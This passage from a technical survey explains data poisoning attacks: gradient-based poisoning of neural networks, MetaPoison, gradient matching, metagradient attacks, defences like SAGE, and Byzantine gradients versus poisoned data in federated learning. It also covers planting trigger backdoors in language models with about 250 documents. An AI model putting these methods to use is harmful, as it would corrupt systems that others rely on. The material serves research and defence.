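A decision tree with a single split chooses the threshold with the fewest training errors. Suppose the clean examples at 1, 2 and 3 are labelled − and those at 4, 5 and 6 are labelled +, and an attacker adds two copies of a point labelled −. If the copies lie below 4, the tree still classifies every clean example correctly. If they lie between 4 and 5, the best threshold is between the copies and 5, so the tree misclassifies the clean example at 4. Beyond 6, the copies are harmless again. As the copies move from left to right, the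 number of misclassified clean examples jumps from 0 to 1 and later back to 0, and its slope is zero everywhere else. A random forest averages many trees, which makes the jumps smaller but leaves flat stretches between them.

Attackers can instead flip labels, or try many candidate points and retrain the tree on each, which is slow but requires no derivatives. They can also use the smooth surrogate mentioned earlier, if the poison built on it harms the forest too.

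### What carries over between learners

Wherever training minimises a smooth objective, the attacker can use implicit differentiation to get a linear system to solve, and most of the formulas for ridge regression apply to other squared-error models with small changes. The rest of the derivation depends on the learner. LASSO needs a rule for the point where its penalty is not differentiable, regression needs an extra derivative for the response, and categorical data needs a search over whole columns. In matrix factorisation, the attacker must handle solutions that can be rotated without changing the objective.

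The centroid detector needs no such system because its solution is a simple average, which also made it possible to prove how far an attacker could move the centroid. Single linkage and decision trees have no smooth objective to differentiate, so an attack on them must exploit the algorithm's rule for joining groups or choosing a split.

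## Gradient-based poisoning of neural networks

Neural networks also learn by minimising a smooth loss, but the poisoning gradient derived earlier does not apply to them. That derivation requires a single exact minimum. Network training usually stops before reaching one, at weights that depend on the random initial weights and the order of the examples, so the attacker has no single solution whose change they could calculate.

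The Hessian is another obstacle because it is far too large to build for a big network. The conjugate gradient method avoids building it but assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Where training stops, the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and the method can then fail.

### Differentiating backwards through training

Muñoz-González and colleagues do without the minimum and differentiate the training procedure itself. Suppose the learner takes T steps of gradient descent with step size η, each of the form

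wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇w𝓛(x_c, wₜ).

Each step is a smooth function of the weights before it and of the poisoning point, so the chain rule connects the point to the final weights. The attacker works through the steps in reverse, carrying a list u, which starts as the validation gradient ∇w L at the final weights, and a running total G, which starts at zero. For each step, from the last to the first, the attacker updates

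G ← G − η (∇x∇w𝓛) u,

u ← u − η (∇²w𝓛) u,

using the second derivatives at the weights where that step began. At the start of training, G is the poisoning gradient. The calculation needs no inverse and no stationarity condition, because it describes the model that exists after T steps, however far that model is from a minimum.

In the ridge example with the poison at x = 1, suppose training starts at w = 0 with η = 0.1 and stops after two steps. The weight goes to 0.3 and then to 0.39, short of the minimum at 0.429. Working backwards through the steps gives a poisoning gradient of 0.195, with 0.159 from the last step and 0.037 from the first. The gradient for the fully trained model was 0.233, so stopping early makes it smaller but doesn't change its direction.

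The backward pass needs the weights from every step, and storing them all takes too much memory for a large network. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore recompute them by running training in reverse, adding back the gradient that each step subtracted. They state that this works for gradient descent with a fixed step size, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, point out that plain gradient descent is not reversible, because undoing a step exactly requires the gradient at the earlier weights, which the attacker is still trying to recover. In the ridge example, adding back the gradient at 0.39 gives 0.363 instead of 0.3, and the published procedure returns a poisoning gradient of 0.219 instead of 0.195. Smaller steps reduce the error. Gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can be reversed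 exactly except for rounding errors.

The white-box results came from very small networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of ten units, trained on 100 examples, to detect spam and ransomware. When poison made up 15% of the training data, the network's error on spam rose to as much as 25%, compared with 30% for two linear classifiers. On ransomware, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models.

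By contrast, the error of a digit-reading network with more than 450,000 parameters hardly changed when Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten poisoning points to 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. In the same test, the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. They suggest that deep networks may be more resilient, at least against such a small amount of poison. However, the attack could also have been too weak, and later attacks on networks did much better.

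### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, studied how a model's predictions depend on each of its training examples. Suppose someone increases the weight of one example z in the training objective by a small amount ε. By the same argument that gave the poisoning gradient, the trained parameters move at the rate

dw*/dε = −(∇²w𝓛)⁻¹ ∇w ℓ(z),

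and the loss L on a test example changes at the rate

−(∇w L)ᵀ (∇²w𝓛)⁻¹ ∇w ℓ(z).

This number is the *influence* of z on the test example. Differentiating it with respect to the features of z, with the trained model held fixed, gives the poisoning gradient again. An attacker can therefore use influence to choose which training examples to alter, and its derivative to decide how to alter them.

Influence is a linear estimate, so it becomes unreliable when one example changes the model a lot. Adding the poisoning point at x = 1 to the clean ridge example raises the validation loss by 0.149, but the influence formula, evaluated at the clean model, predicts an increase of 0.079. The example has only two clean points, so adding a third is a large change. In a dataset of thousands, the estimate for a single point would usually be much closer.

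According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, Koh and Liang avoided the problem of non-convex training by keeping the network's earlier layers fixed and attacking a logistic classifier trained on the features from its penultimate layer. That classifier has a convex loss, so the derivation holds. This setup matches a victim who downloads a trained network and refits only its last layer. If the victim retrains the whole network, the features change as well, and poison built for the old features may no longer work. Researchers also apply the influence formula to whole networks with an approximate inverse, but Engstrom and colleagues say the formula is then no longer guaranteed to be correct.

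### Looking two steps ahead on many networks

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) attacks networks that the victim trains from scratch. The attack is targeted and clean-label. The attacker picks one test image, such as a bird, and slightly alters training images of dogs, keeping their label "dog", so that the trained network classifies the bird as a dog.

They differentiate through only two training steps. If X_p stands for the poisoned images, α for the learner's step size and L_adv for the loss on the target image with the attacker's label, one update is

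w₁ = w₀ − α ∇w𝓛(X_p, w₀),

w₂ = w₁ − α ∇w𝓛(X_p, w₁),

X_p ← X_p − β ∇X_p L_adv(w₂),

where 𝓛 also covers the clean images and β sets the size of the change. After each update, the attacker moves any pixel that has changed too much back within the permitted range.

Looking two steps ahead is a crude approximation to a single network's training run of about 100,000 steps. But the attacker needs poison that works at any stage of any training run, and for this purpose a rough gradient averaged over many runs can be better than a precise gradient for one. Huang and colleagues found that poison built on one network fitted that network's weights at that stage of training, and failed to steer a new network with different starting weights.

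They therefore use 24 networks at different stages of training and average the gradient over all of them. The one trained longest has completed only about 24 *epochs*, or passes through the data, whereas the victim trains for 200. After each of the 60 updates to the poison, every network trains for one more epoch. A network that reaches the last stage starts again with new random weights.

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They changed pixel values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and also shifted the colours slightly. For each pair of classes, they built poison for ten target images and trained six new networks per target. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the target received the attacker's label in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the classes. The success rate fell most as the poisoned share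 dropped from 1% to 0.1%, but some attacks still worked with 0.01%, or five images.

An attacker can use the method for other aims by changing L_adv. In one test, the poison came from the target's own class and was meant to make the model assign the target to any other class. Someone might do this by submitting altered photographs so that a face identification system later fails to recognize them. The attack succeeded for 100% of the bird targets and 95% of the aeroplanes, but the test used ten times as much poison as the main experiment and counted any wrong label as a success.

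### Matching the direction of a gradient

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, removed the simulated training steps altogether. The simplest way to make a network misclassify a target would be to put the target in the training set with the wrong label. Training would then follow the gradient

g_adv = ∇w ℓ(target, attacker's label),

but a human checker would notice the wrong label. Geiping and colleagues instead alter correctly labelled images until their combined training gradient, g_poison, points in nearly the same direction. They minimise

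1 − (g_adv · g_poison) / (‖g_adv‖ ‖g_poison‖),

which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they are opposed. Gradient cancelling, described earlier, instead makes the total gradient vanish at parameters fixed in advance. An attacker who could submit gradients directly would not have to disguise one as a set of images.

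The alignment matters because each training step moves the weights against the training gradient. If that gradient forms an acute angle with g_adv, a small enough step also lowers the loss on the mislabelled target, even though the target is not in the training data.

Geiping and colleagues state a theorem of this kind, but the step-size condition they print has a ratio upside down. If the gradient of the attacker's loss changes no faster than a rate Λ, and g is the victim's training gradient, the step size α must satisfy

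α Λ < 2 cos(angle) ‖g_adv‖ / ‖g‖.

The printed condition has the ratio ‖g‖ / ‖g_adv‖. Suppose the attacker's loss is w²/2 (so Λ is 1), the weight is 0.1 and the training gradient is 1. The printed condition then allows steps of almost 10, but a step of 1 moves the weight to −0.9 and raises the attacker's loss from 0.005 to 0.405. The corrected condition limits the step to 0.2. The argument still holds with this correction, but it assumes that the gradients stay aligned throughout training, while the attacker aligns them only for one set of weights.

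That assumption held well enough in the experiments. The average cosine between the training gradient and g_adv stayed positive throughout training in a poisoned network. In a clean network it turned negative after the first phase, so ordinary training worked against the attacker.

The attack needs one trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and only the training images that the attacker intends to alter. It runs eight times from random starting changes and keeps the poison with the best alignment. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and pixel changes of up to 16, it succeeded in 90% of trials on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. Both figures are averages over ten targets, with eight new networks for each.

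*Data augmentation*, the standard practice of randomly cropping and flipping training images, would have prevented most of this success. In one comparison, the success rate fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victim used augmentation. Geiping and colleagues then applied random shifts and flips while optimising the poison, which raised the rate to 91%.

The attack needed little enough computation to be used on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. Poisoning 0.05% of them, with pixel changes of up to 8, changed the label that a ResNet-18 trained from scratch gave the target in 80% of trials. Geiping and colleagues' attack took less than four hours, while they estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days on a graphics processor to poison ImageNet.

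### Success rates under equal conditions

These papers tested different networks, training procedures and limits on visible changes, so their success rates are hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated four earlier attacks in settings close to the originals, then changed one condition at a time. They averaged each result over 100 trials.

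Two of the attacks are targeted. *Feature collision* alters a training image until its features inside the network nearly match the target's. *Convex polytope* surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images. The other two are backdoor attacks whose poisoned images are meant to look natural.

In the original settings, the four attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials. Data augmentation reduced the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. The original tests of both attacks used the Adam optimiser, and networks trained with the more common stochastic gradient descent were significantly harder to poison. The success rate of one of the backdoor attacks fell from 69% to as low as 18% when Schwarzschild and colleagues switched to ResNet-18.

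Some poisoned images were also far from clean-label. The feature collision attack had made a cat unrecognisable, and the convex polytope attack had covered an aeroplane in noise. When Schwarzschild and colleagues limited the change in each pixel's value to 8, all four attacks became less effective.

The resulting benchmark sets common conditions, which for training from scratch on CIFAR-10 are 1% poison and pixel changes of up to 8. Geiping and colleagues report that all four older attacks scored 0% on ResNet-18 under these rules. Gradient matching scored 45%, or 55% when the attacker optimised the poison on four networks instead of one. This supports the claim that gradient matching is an advance, but its 45% score is about half the 90% from the test that allowed changes of up to 16.

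Schwarzschild and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of stating the budget as a percentage of the training data. When they kept the percentage fixed and changed the size of the dataset, the success rate could change a great deal. A budget of 1% therefore does not describe an attack's strength unless the paper also gives the number of training images.

Retraining remains a problem even when the victim uses the expected network and settings, because new random weights lead to a different solution. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, address this by optimising the poison for the worst case among nearby weights. For a targeted attack, the attacker chooses X_p to minimise

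max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L_adv(w* + v),

where w* is the model trained on the poison, v is a shift in its weights and ρ limits the size of the shift.

For example, one set of poison might give an attacker's loss of 0.1 at w* but 3 a short distance away, while another gives 0.4 throughout the neighbourhood. Minimising the ordinary objective selects the first set, which would probably fail after retraining, while minimising the sharpness-aware objective selects the second. The sharpness-aware method is a heuristic because a network trained from new random weights may end up much further than ρ from w*. MetaPoison handles the same uncertainty by sampling different training runs, which takes much more computation.

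### Why overall accuracy is harder to damage

A targeted attack has to change one prediction. The target is usually not in the training set, so no clean example directly contradicts the false label, and a large network is flexible enough to fit one more exception. An availability attack, by contrast, has to spoil predictions on images that resemble thousands of correctly labelled ones. Here the network's flexibility hinders the attacker, because the network can fit the poison without changing its predictions elsewhere. This explanation is consistent with Lu and colleagues' calculation that reaching harmful target networks takes very large amounts of poison.

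Engstrom and colleagues write that, until recently, it was difficult even to lower a network's accuracy by more percentage points than the percentage of data poisoned. They improved on this by computing the poisoning gradient exactly through all of training. They call this kind of derivative a *metagradient* because it applies to any choice made before training, including the data and the learning rate.

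Their algorithm, REPLAY, uses the backward calculation described above but does not try to reverse the training steps. It saves the model at a few points and, when the backward pass needs an intermediate state, runs training again from the nearest saved point. This requires fixing all random choices so that the second run repeats the first. For T steps and a chosen number k, REPLAY stores on the order of k log_k T states and trains 1 + log_k T times. With 4,096 steps and k = 16, that is about 48 saved states and four training runs, instead of 4,096 saved states and one run. Differentiating each step also takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

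For standard training procedures, even exact metagradients were often infinite and generally useless, because tiny changes to the data had erratic effects on the trained model. Engstrom and colleagues looked for procedures in which the model changed more smoothly with the data. They trained a network on the original images, on slightly altered images and on images altered twice as much, and checked whether the weights kept moving in the same direction. Wider layers, a different order of operations within the network and a smaller final output all helped, with a small loss of accuracy.

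They then attacked a network trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker could replace 1,000 of them, or 2.5%, and used another 10,000 images for validation. Test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, which is about 1,400 more errors on 10,000 test images, or more than one for every poisoned image. The result does not depend on one particular training run, because each step of the attack trained a new network from random weights on shuffled data.

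The attacker knew the learning algorithm, which Engstrom and colleagues had made smoother so that the attack would be easier. When they put the same poison into the training set of a corresponding standard network, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. Some of the damage therefore depends on the smoother algorithm, but most of it also occurs in the standard network.

Gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in the same comparison. Lu and colleagues had reported a much larger drop on CIFAR-10, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own requirement that poisoned images have valid pixel values. The attack by Engstrom and colleagues also had the advantage of optimising the labels as well as the images, whereas gradient cancelling was designed to keep the labels unchanged. Their attack also allows a label to be a mixture of classes, which a dataset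 with one class per image couldn't store. The experiment does not show how much of the 14-point drop would remain with fixed labels.

### Defences for networks

Filters that remove outliers work badly against gradient matching. Geiping and colleagues found that the poisoned images were spread through the network's feature space much like clean ones, so filtering was little better than guessing. *Differentially private training* limits each example's influence and adds noise to the gradients. It reduced the attack's success rate, but getting that rate below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

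A defender who has already identified a few poisoned images may do better. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that an expert has verified 22 images from the training set: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones. They train a separate network on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 other classes, to place similar images close together. For every remaining training image i, they compute

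pᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ),

where j runs over the verified images, sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. They remove the image if pᵢ is at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 0.09, so it would stay in the training set.

They tested this defence, SAGE, on 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 for each setting, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. These are the results against gradient matching with pixel changes of up to 16:

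| Defence | Poisoned images removed | All images removed | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |

Deep k-NN removes images whose labels differ from those of most of their neighbours, Meta-Sift removes the 1,000 images it ranks as most suspicious, and EPIC drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest. SAGE is clearly the best at finding the poison. The success rates are harder to interpret, because Deep k-NN missed 461 of the 500 poisoned images, yet the attack's success fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy also fell by almost five points, although the filter had removed less than half a percent of the data.

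Removing so few images can hardly explain either change. The defended networks may have been trained differently from the undefended ones, and this alone may have weakened the attack. A control run with the same training procedure as the defended runs, but no images removed, would show how much of the improvement comes from SAGE.

This doubt applies less to the results against backdoor attacks, because several rival filters left the success of some of these attacks almost unchanged. SAGE reduced the success of four backdoor attacks from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%, while lowering accuracy by at most 2.4 points. A defence called FLARE reduced the success of all four further, but it removed so much data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

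Finding the two poisoned examples may be the hardest part. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an inspector who never misses one would need to check about 200 random images to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images of this kind. At that rate, annotators would need to check more than 1,400. Han and colleagues expect the examples to come from careful forensic work, perhaps after an incident.

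SAGE also relies on poisoned images resembling each other. An attacker who knew this could make them more varied, though this might weaken the attack. Han and colleagues described this strategy but did not test it, so the success rates apply only to attackers who do not take the defence into account.

### Training text for language models

Text adds a difficulty that images do not have, because a word cannot change by a small amount. Engstrom and colleagues avoid it by differentiating with respect to the weight of each training example instead of its content. At one chosen step of training, they add the term

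Σᵢ zᵢ ℓ(xᵢ)

to the loss, where i runs over all candidate examples and every zᵢ is zero. The term has no effect on training, but its metagradient estimates whether another copy of each example would raise or lower the final loss on a chosen task. They then add or remove copies of a random selection of examples accordingly, and repeat the process.

They used this method to improve a model rather than poison it, selecting training data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, from 270,679 examples of instructions and answers. Training on the selected examples instead of all the data raised accuracy from 35.2% to 36.7% on a set of reasoning tasks and from 41.2% to 42.5% on a test of general knowledge. An attacker could reverse the sign and select the examples that raise the loss. The small gains suggest that choosing among ordinary examples gives limited control over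 a model, although making a model worse may be easier than making it better. An attacker who also wrote the examples would have more freedom.

Attackers may not need gradients for some aims. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters without using gradients to optimise the poisoned documents. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

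This is a more extreme case of the problem Schwarzschild and colleagues found with percentage budgets. If the required number of poisoned documents stays about the same as the dataset grows, the required percentage falls, so a large dataset offers less protection than its size suggests.

The backdoor is easy to plant in one respect, because ordinary text does not contain the trigger and so the clean data does not contradict the behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker can simply add examples of that behaviour to the training data, but these are conspicuous to anyone who reads them. In the image attacks, gradients let the attacker avoid including the target with its false label, and affect an image that carries no trigger. Optimised text might offer the same advantages, but Souly and colleagues did not compare it with plain examples, so their result does not show whether gradients would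 reduce the number of poisoned documents needed or make them harder to find.

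## Manipulated gradients and poisoned data compared

In *distributed training*, a server sends a model's current parameters to workers. Each worker computes the gradient of the training loss on its own examples and sends it back. The server averages the gradients, updates the parameters by taking a step in the opposite direction, and starts the next round. In *federated learning*, a common version, the workers are phones, hospitals or other parties that do not share their data.

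Because the server has no access to the data, an attacker who controls a worker can send any list of numbers as the worker's gradient. Researchers call such a worker *Byzantine*, after a 1982 puzzle by Lamport and colleagues in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The false gradient replaces an ordinary training gradient, so it affects the parameters directly.

### One round with ten workers

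Suppose a model has one parameter and nine workers send a gradient of +1, so the parameter should decrease. The tenth worker sends −19. The server averages the gradients to get (9 − 19)/10 = −1, and the parameter increases. To produce any mean m, the attacker sends 10m − 9. One malicious worker can therefore control the server's step if the attacker can estimate what the others send.

If the server takes the median instead, it sorts the ten numbers and uses the midpoint of the fifth and sixth, which is +1. Sending minus a million would not change this. But with five false workers, the median drops to −9.

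The median is an example of *robust aggregation*, which replaces the mean with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. For models with many parameters, the server can take the median of each gradient entry, or a *trimmed mean*, which drops the largest and smallest values before averaging. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. No rule can guarantee a good result once half of the workers are false, because either half could be the honest one.

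### The limits on a data point

A worker that follows the protocol but uses poisoned data can only send gradients that some dataset produces. With one weight w, the logistic gradient given earlier is −y x / (1 + exp(y w x)) for an example (x, y). If the system accepts only features between −1 and 1, this gradient also lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose that nine honest workers hold examples at x = 1 labelled −. At w = 0, each sends a gradient of +0.5. The tenth worker holds the same examples labelled + and sends −0.5, the lowest value that permitted data can produce at this weight. The mean is 0.4, so training still moves in the right direction. If the tenth worker sent a false gradient of −9.5 instead, the mean would be −0.5 and training would move in the wrong direction.

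As training continues, the honest gradients shrink and the poisoned one grows, until they cancel at w = −2.2. The model then gives the honest label a probability of 90%. The attacker has lowered the model's confidence without changing its prediction, and no other permitted data would have a larger effect.

In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a similar limit for softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to K classes. If no feature is negative, a worker's gradient differs from the honest average by at most 2√K times the greatest length of any worker's average feature vector, however many labels the attacker changes.

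The limit disappears if the features are unbounded. At w = 0, a single example at x = 19 labelled + gives the gradient −9.5. But an attacker who poisons data has another disadvantage, because the data usually has to be in place before training starts, while a false worker can react to every new version of the model.

### A setting where the two attacks are equivalent

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that poisoned data can sometimes achieve the same result as false gradients. They study *personalised* federated learning, where each user n trains a separate model θₙ and a global model ρ connects them. Training minimises

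Σₙ 𝓛ₙ(θₙ) + λ Σₙ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²,

where 𝓛ₙ is the loss on user n's data. In each round, the user reports 2λ(ρ − θₙ), the gradient of the penalty with respect to ρ. The report depends on how far the user's model is from the global one, so the limit on the gradient of a single example does not apply to it.

To replace a false gradient with data, the attacker works out which personal model would produce that gradient, uses this model to label a large number of inputs, and submits the labelled inputs. Suppose nine honest users have so much data that their models stay at +1. The global model is then the average of their nine models and the attacker's. To move it to −1, the attacker needs a personal model at −19, the same number as before, and can get it by submitting data labelled by a model with that weight.

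The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and a false gradient that settles at a fixed value. It also requires that enough consistently labelled data brings a user's model as close as desired to the one that produced the labels. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression have this property. They set no limit on how much data the attacker may submit.

In linear regression, one poisoned example can bring the global model to any target, but the example's features grow in proportion to the number of users N and its label in proportion to N², so a basic outlier filter could catch it. With features of ordinary size, the attack takes on the order of N² examples.

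Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier for MNIST, with ten honest users who each held 6,000 images. The attacker wanted the model to classify every digit as the next one, and 9 as 0. At first, the attack used false gradients. In each round, the attacker used the last change in the global model to work out what the other users had sent, then chose the gradient that would bring the model closest to the target. The researchers then converted the result into 2,000 labelled images, equal to 3.3% of the honest users' total, and the global model learned the shifted labels.

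The poison consisted of random patterns close to the boundaries between classes, where labels are most informative about the boundaries' position. Some pixel values were outside the valid range. A version with valid pixels was equally effective but needed significantly more images.

The attacker in this experiment must receive the global model during training and know the learning rate, but does not need to see anyone else's data. The theorem itself concerns a dataset that stays fixed across rounds.

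The proof does not cover whole neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing the predictions, so data cannot determine a unique set of parameters. The result can apply to the last layer if the other layers are fixed and the attacker can construct inputs with any desired features.

Removing the square from the penalty, so that it becomes λ‖ρ − θₙ‖, also gives some protection because no user's report can then be longer than λ. In the example with ten users, the global model becomes the median of the personal models and stays at +1. The false-gradient attack on MNIST failed against this penalty.

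### Turning a false gradient into images

Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, attack whole neural networks. Their attacker adds new poisoned images to the batch at every training step:

1. Estimate the honest gradient from a separate set of images from the same source.
2. Choose a false gradient that would disrupt training.
3. Search for images and labels whose gradients come as close to it as possible, keeping every pixel value valid.
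4. Add these images to the batch.

The third step is *gradient inversion*, a technique from privacy research that reconstructs training images from the gradients they produced. In privacy research, an exact solution exists, namely the original image. A false gradient may match no image, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, while the gradient has one for each of the 1.6 million parameters of the network in the main experiments. Gradient matching, the method of Geiping and colleagues, is easier because its target is the gradient of a real image with a false label.

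Bouaziz and colleagues tried three false gradients. *Gradient ascent* reverses the average gradient. *Orthogonal gradient* makes the average perpendicular to the honest gradient so that training stalls. *Little is Enough* shifts each entry of the honest average by a chosen number of standard deviations, which makes the false gradient harder to distinguish from honest ones.

With stochastic gradient descent and plain averaging, Little is Enough made training diverge in three of four runs when poisoned images made up 1% of each batch. At the same percentage, the other two attacks at most slowed training slightly.

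The Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradients before each step, gave a very different result. The table shows the best validation accuracy during training. Without an attack, this was 67.1%, and random guessing would give 10%.

| Poisoned share of each batch | Ascent, false gradients | Ascent, images | Little is Enough, false gradients | Little is Enough, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.0% | 66.4% | 10.2% | 66.3% |
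| 5% | 9.8% | 66.5% | 10.3% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 63.6% | 10.1% | 65.7% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 61.2% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

Both versions of each attack had the same access and the same budget, so the comparison directly measures how much effectiveness the attacker loses by having to send images instead of gradients. The images still slowed training. With 20% poison from the ascent attack, the network reached its best accuracy after 34 passes through the data instead of 4, which would be expensive for a large model.

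The attacker knows the optimiser, the aggregation rule and the network's weights at every step, but not the honest images in the batch. Bouaziz and colleagues call this threat model impractical for now, but chose it to give both attacks equal access. In the experiment by Engstrom and colleagues, the attacker had to fix the poison before training and lowered accuracy by 14 points. The attacker in the Bouaziz experiment could choose new images at every step, which probably explains part of the difference in results.

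The attack also became weaker when the poisoned images had to stay close to real ones. A defender would lose less by keeping the best version of the network from before training diverged.

### Robust rules against poisoned data

A server that holds all the data can also use robust aggregation by applying it to the gradients of individual examples. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) proposes this as a general defence against poisoning, but warns that aggregation rules with weak guarantees allow damaging attacks.

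Bouaziz and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, which averages the gradients that lie closest to their neighbours, and set it to tolerate 10% poison. At budgets of 1% and 5%, it rejected almost all the images from the ascent attack but accepted more than 90% of those from Little is Enough. At 5%, Little is Enough reduced accuracy drastically. But accepted images did not always cause damage, and Multi-Krum made the network more robust overall.

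Robust rules have another weakness, which affects honest workers. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) notes that many of them perform worse when the honest gradients vary considerably, as they do when workers hold different kinds of data. In the table below, the mean of the nine honest gradients is always 1:

| Nine honest workers send | Tenth worker sends | Mean | Median |
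|---|---|---|---|
| all +1 | −19 | −1 | 1 |
| six 0, three +3 | −19 | −1 | 0 |
| six 0, three +3 | −3 | 0.6 | 0 |

The median ignores the three workers that send +3, as if they were outliers. In the last row, the tenth worker has poisoned data and cannot send anything below −3, so the plain mean is closer to the honest value than the median is.

Peng and colleagues prove a general version of this for attackers who change only labels. If the workers' data differ enough, the remaining error under the plain mean grows in proportion to δ², where δ is the share of poisoned workers, and no method that treats all workers alike can improve on that rate. Their bound for the trimmed mean has an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², which is about 1.6 when 10% of workers are poisoned and 25 when 40% are.

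In their experiments, one of ten workers had flipped labels. When the researchers divided MNIST randomly among the workers, softmax regression did clearly worse with the mean than with the robust rules. When each worker held a single digit, the mean did best, although accuracy fell under every rule. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the poisoned worker held the only images of one digit. The attacks did not optimise any images, so the results do not show that the mean would withstand a stronger data attack. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies the same question in networks of workers without a central server.

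*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) compares manipulated gradients with poisoned data when f of the n workers misbehave and the aggregation rule averages the n − f gradients that agree most closely. Earlier theory gave similar guarantees against both attacks, but only for how well the model fits the honest training data. Boudou and colleagues study how much the model changes when one honest example changes, because a model that is highly sensitive to single examples can make larger errors on new data.

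Poisoned data alone can make the rule unstable. Suppose three workers send gradients of 0, −1 and 0.9, and the server averages the closest two, which gives 0.45. If poisoning one of the first worker's ten examples changes that worker's gradient to −0.1, the closest pair becomes −0.1 and −1, and the average falls to −0.55. The plain mean would have changed by only about 0.03.

False gradients can make this worse, because the attacker can send values that no data would produce and can change them in response to the honest workers. If f of the n workers misbehave and f is at least n/3, the added sensitivity is, up to constant factors, f/(n − f) with poisoned data and at least √(f/(n − 2f)) with false gradients. For seven attackers among fifteen workers, these expressions are about 0.9 and 2.6.

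In a numerical test with fifteen workers, false gradients led to a larger gap between training and test loss than poisoned data did, for every number of attackers from one to seven. The test used an artificial problem designed to bring out the worst case, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary training. When fewer than a third of the workers misbehave, nobody has proved that the two attacks differ by more than a constant factor.

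### When one attack can stand in for the other

A defence that withstands f workers sending arbitrary false gradients also withstands f workers with poisoned data, because the false gradients could be the same ones that poisoned data would produce. The guarantee therefore covers both attacks, as long as the poisoned data is confined to f workers. If an attacker poisons 1% of the examples and spreads them across all ten workers, every worker's gradient is affected, and a guarantee that covers three false workers does not apply.

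Estimates of the damage from false gradients apply to poisoned data only under much narrower conditions. In the convex, personalised models of Farhadkhani and colleagues, an attacker with enough freedom over the data can achieve whatever a converging false gradient can. For a neural network, or a system that limits its inputs or the number of examples per user, false gradients may do far more damage than poisoned data can.

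The distinction also affects which defence to choose. Boudou and colleagues suggest *zero-knowledge proofs*, cryptographic checks that let a worker show that it computed its gradient from data fixed in advance, without revealing the data. These proofs would rule out false gradients but not poisoned data. If the workers held very different data and the attacker could change only labels, a server using the proofs might do better with the plain mean than with a robust rule.

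## When poison made for one learner harms another

An attacker who does not know the victim's model can build the poison on a surrogate model. *Transfer* is how well that poison works against the victim's model. Demontis and colleagues measure it by the victim model's loss on clean validation examples after training on the poisoned data.

If poison raises a victim's error to 12%, we need to compare that with its error without poison, its error under a white-box attack of the same size, and its error when the same number of randomly mislabelled examples are added instead. Most studies report only some of these figures.

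### Four ways a surrogate can differ

With *new training data*, the attacker has examples from the same source as the victim's, but not the same ones. The attack on LASSO with PDF files and Jagielski and colleagues' attack on regression, both described earlier, remained fairly effective under this change. With *new settings*, the victim uses the same learner but configures it differently, for example with another value of the constant C in a support vector machine. With a *new learner*, the attacker builds the poison on one method, such as logistic regression, and the victim uses another.

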